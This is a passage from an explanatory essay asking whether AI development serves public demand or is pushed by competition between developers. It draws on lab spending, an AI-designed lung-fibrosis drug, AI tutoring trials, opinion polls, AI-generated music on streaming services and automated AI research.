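The companies' spending plans look more like technology push. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, which is about eleven years of revenue at the October rate. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year. That is more than its current annual sales, so it is betting on customers it doesn't have yet. Its losses were growing even as its quarterly revenue reached $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly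 revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's annual rate of sales hadn't risen for two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections. None of this is unusual for a company that needs large equipment. Railways also had to lay track before they could sell tickets, and many went bankrupt because too few passengers came.

### A drug for scarred lungs

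Some AI development addresses needs that existed long before AI. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and many patients die within five years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but not stop it. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target protein and to design rentosertib, a molecule that inhibits it.

Insilico first tested whether the drug worked in a trial of 71 patients in China. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Fewer than twenty patients took the highest dose, so the result could easily be too optimistic. On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years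 if all goes well.

These patients clearly need a better drug, but the race between frontier developers had little to do with the development of this one. Insilico used specialised systems and began testing the molecule in people in 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Do AI tutors help students learn?

The frontier companies' products have had mixed results in schools. The best results came from Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI, describes a trial there with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classes used Gemini in about half their lessons. Their students worked in pairs with a version that mostly asks guiding questions instead of giving answers.

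Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The margin of error was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it had registered its analysis in advance, and an outside company prepared and gave the tests. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) also reports that requests for help with building a skill rose from 68 percent of students' queries in the first week to 90 percent in the last.

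Students who started out stronger gained more. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.06, so the students who most needed help benefited least. It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from Gemini, because the other classes continued with ordinary lessons and didn't get the tablets or the structured work in pairs.

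*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Over two years, randomly chosen students practised mathematics with an AI tutor on Khan Academy, a learning website. They gained about as much as students typically do from Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of the exercises in which they made a mistake.

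An AI tutor seems to have done harm at a large American public university. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would have the tutor on their course websites in autumn 2025. Students with access participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. About 74 percent of their requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work.

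| Trial | Who took part | How students got the tutor | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students aged 13 or older | In lessons led by a teacher | +0.26 after eight weeks |
| Tennessee | Students in 18 middle schools | During daily practice, if they chose to ask | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |
| American university | 2,379 undergraduates | On the course website, if they chose to ask | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |

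A fall of 0.37 standard deviations would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. But the trial had only 30 instructors, so a few strict markers could have affected the result, and the tutor ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) praises this kind of rigorous research but questions the conclusion. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the university trial with another study by the same researcher, in which a little practice with AI seemed to help struggling middle-school students.

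These trials suggest that the arrangement of the lesson matters at least as much as the model, and that demand for a tool can differ from the need for it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that students did better on their work with an AI tool, but that the effects were mixed when they later worked without it. A student who finishes her homework in half the time has good reason to pay for the tool, even if she has learned less. By November there were 52 such studies, but an updated edition of the review (2026) still describes the evidence as sparse.

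### What do people say they want?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, 64 percent held this view, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 percent said it was too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports similar figures from a February poll, in which 63 percent said "too quickly" and 2 percent "too slowly".

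Rivalry with China is not most people's main concern either. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very important government aim. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose careful development. That question probably overstates support for caution, because few people object to being careful and the only reason it gave for speed was foreign competition.

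American polls are a poor guide to what the world wants from AI, although American companies build most of the leading models. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), which covered 9,000 people in eight countries, found that 61 percent of Brazilians thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 percent across all eight countries. In the United States the share was 37 percent, down 17 points in a year.

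The polls show widespread unease about the pace of AI, but they don't measure what people would give up to slow it down. Respondents can say AI is moving too fast without giving up anything. A patient with scarred lungs might say so and still want Insilico to hurry.

### Music that few people play

AI-made music is a clear case of supply exceeding demand. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks, but only 1 to 3 percent of what people play is AI-generated.

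AI music has a smaller audience than its share of plays suggests. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of plays of AI music in 2025 were fraudulent, usually because someone had programmed computers to play the tracks in order to collect royalties. If AI music accounts for 2 percent of all plays and 85 percent of those are fraudulent, people listening to AI music account for only about 0.3 percent of all plays.

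Deezer has some influence over these figures because it leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, and it also sells the software that detects them. Listeners might play more AI music if Deezer suggested it, since 97 percent of people in its 2025 survey couldn't tell AI songs from human ones. Still, the programs that make these songs are certainly in demand among the people who upload them, many of whom don't care whether anyone listens.

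### AI that builds AI

Frontier developers also build AI for their own use. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", as Curi and colleagues report. The company was already using AI heavily in its own work, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes its internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

Very few members of the public have asked for an automated AI researcher, but very few have asked for machine tools either, though they buy the cars and washing machines made with them. Developers can argue that a faster researcher will produce better drugs and tutors sooner. They may be right, but OpenAI already has to choose between aims, and it puts self-improvement ahead of mathematical research. A patient who wants a new drug might prefer that OpenAI use its computing power for biology now rather than for an AI that could do better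 biology in three years.

### Why buying, asking and waiting give different answers

Sales reflect only what buyers want, so they leave out the cashiers a shop replaces and the neighbours of a data centre. They also leave out people who can't pay. The tutoring trial in Sierra Leone, for example, depended more on philanthropic support from Google.org and the Gates Foundation than on the students' spending.

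People's stated views of AI also conflict with their use of it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51 to 38 percent, while the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that views were becoming more negative over much the same period. An AI enthusiast would say that people's actions are a more truthful guide than their answers. A critic could say that people adapt their aims to whatever tools they have, as Winner thought, so their use of AI does not prove that they need it.

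A simpler explanation for some of the conflict is that people may use a product only because everyone else does. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in 2023 with American students and the video app TikTok. On average, students wanted $59 to give up the app for four weeks while their friends kept using it, but they were willing to pay $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. AI may sometimes work the same way. If most applicants for a job use AI to polish their letters, an applicant who doesn't may look careless, so each of them uses it even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

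People can also use AI products by accident. Deezer's survey found that 74 percent of people who stream music thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated songs. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 percent had at least one. These listeners clearly hadn't all chosen AI music on purpose, although the survey covered a different group and some of the new users may have had only one such song.

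Finally, a general ability may serve needs that nobody has named yet. Lasers are now used to treat patients, but no patient was asking for one in 1960. This possibility is a good reason not to demand a list of uses before every piece of research, but it could justify any project, because nobody can prove that a technology will never be useful. It also supports small investments better than large ones. Maiman's employer spent roughly $50,000 on the first laser, so little would have been lost if nobody had found a use for it.

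### What would developers build if they had no rivals?

One way to separate need from competition is to imagine a single company with all of today's AI researchers, chips and customers, and no chance of a competitor. Whatever that company would still build doesn't depend on competition. If it would build the same things more slowly, competition affects only how fast they are built.

A slower pace wouldn't necessarily be better for the public. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to invent, because a new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. A company without rivals might therefore hold back something that people badly need.

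The release of the first popular chatbots comes close to a real test of whether competition drives AI development. Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't offer it to the general public, and its managers worried that mistakes would damage the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public less than four months later. Anthropic had also finished an early version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022, but held it back until March 2023, partly to avoid setting off a race.

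Both companies had built chatbots before they faced a popular competitor, so the rivalry mainly changed when people could use them. Hundreds of millions of people soon wanted chatbots, which suggests that Google had been withholding something useful. But Google had reason to be cautious. Bard made a factual mistake in its first advertisement, and the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google may also have been protecting its search business, as Arrow would have predicted.

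Competition has probably made AI cheaper too. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach that level can charge extra until rivals catch up. Without rivals, it could have kept charging extra, and fewer people could have afforded what they needed.

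The best evidence that competition speeds up AI research is that the heads of the leading companies have called for a slowdown. If they were sincere, they are moving faster than they would without competitors. Gan's model supports the same conclusion, though the size of the effect depends heavily on its assumptions.

There is less evidence about what a developer without competitors would build. It would surely still sell chatbots and coding tools, because people pay for them. Rentosertib would also exist, since its makers never depended on the frontier race. Ending the race would still leave some products that people could do without, including most of the fake music, because the people who upload it want royalties however many companies make the software.

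Without competition, automated AI research would probably change the most. A lone company would still want cheaper researchers, but it could spend a year checking each system before letting it help design the next. It also wouldn't need to keep up with the frontier, and that need was one of Pachocki's main reasons for the work. Competition therefore seems to drive automated AI research more than other AI projects, even though the fewest people outside the industry have asked for it.

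The companies' records could show whether this guess is right. If OpenAI or Anthropic moved computing power from customers or safety work to automated research each time a rival released a better model, that would be good evidence that the race was setting their priorities. If the split stayed about the same regardless of what rivals did, the companies would probably be pursuing automated research for its own sake. The outside evaluators now working inside both companies may be able to see these records, if their agreements allow it.
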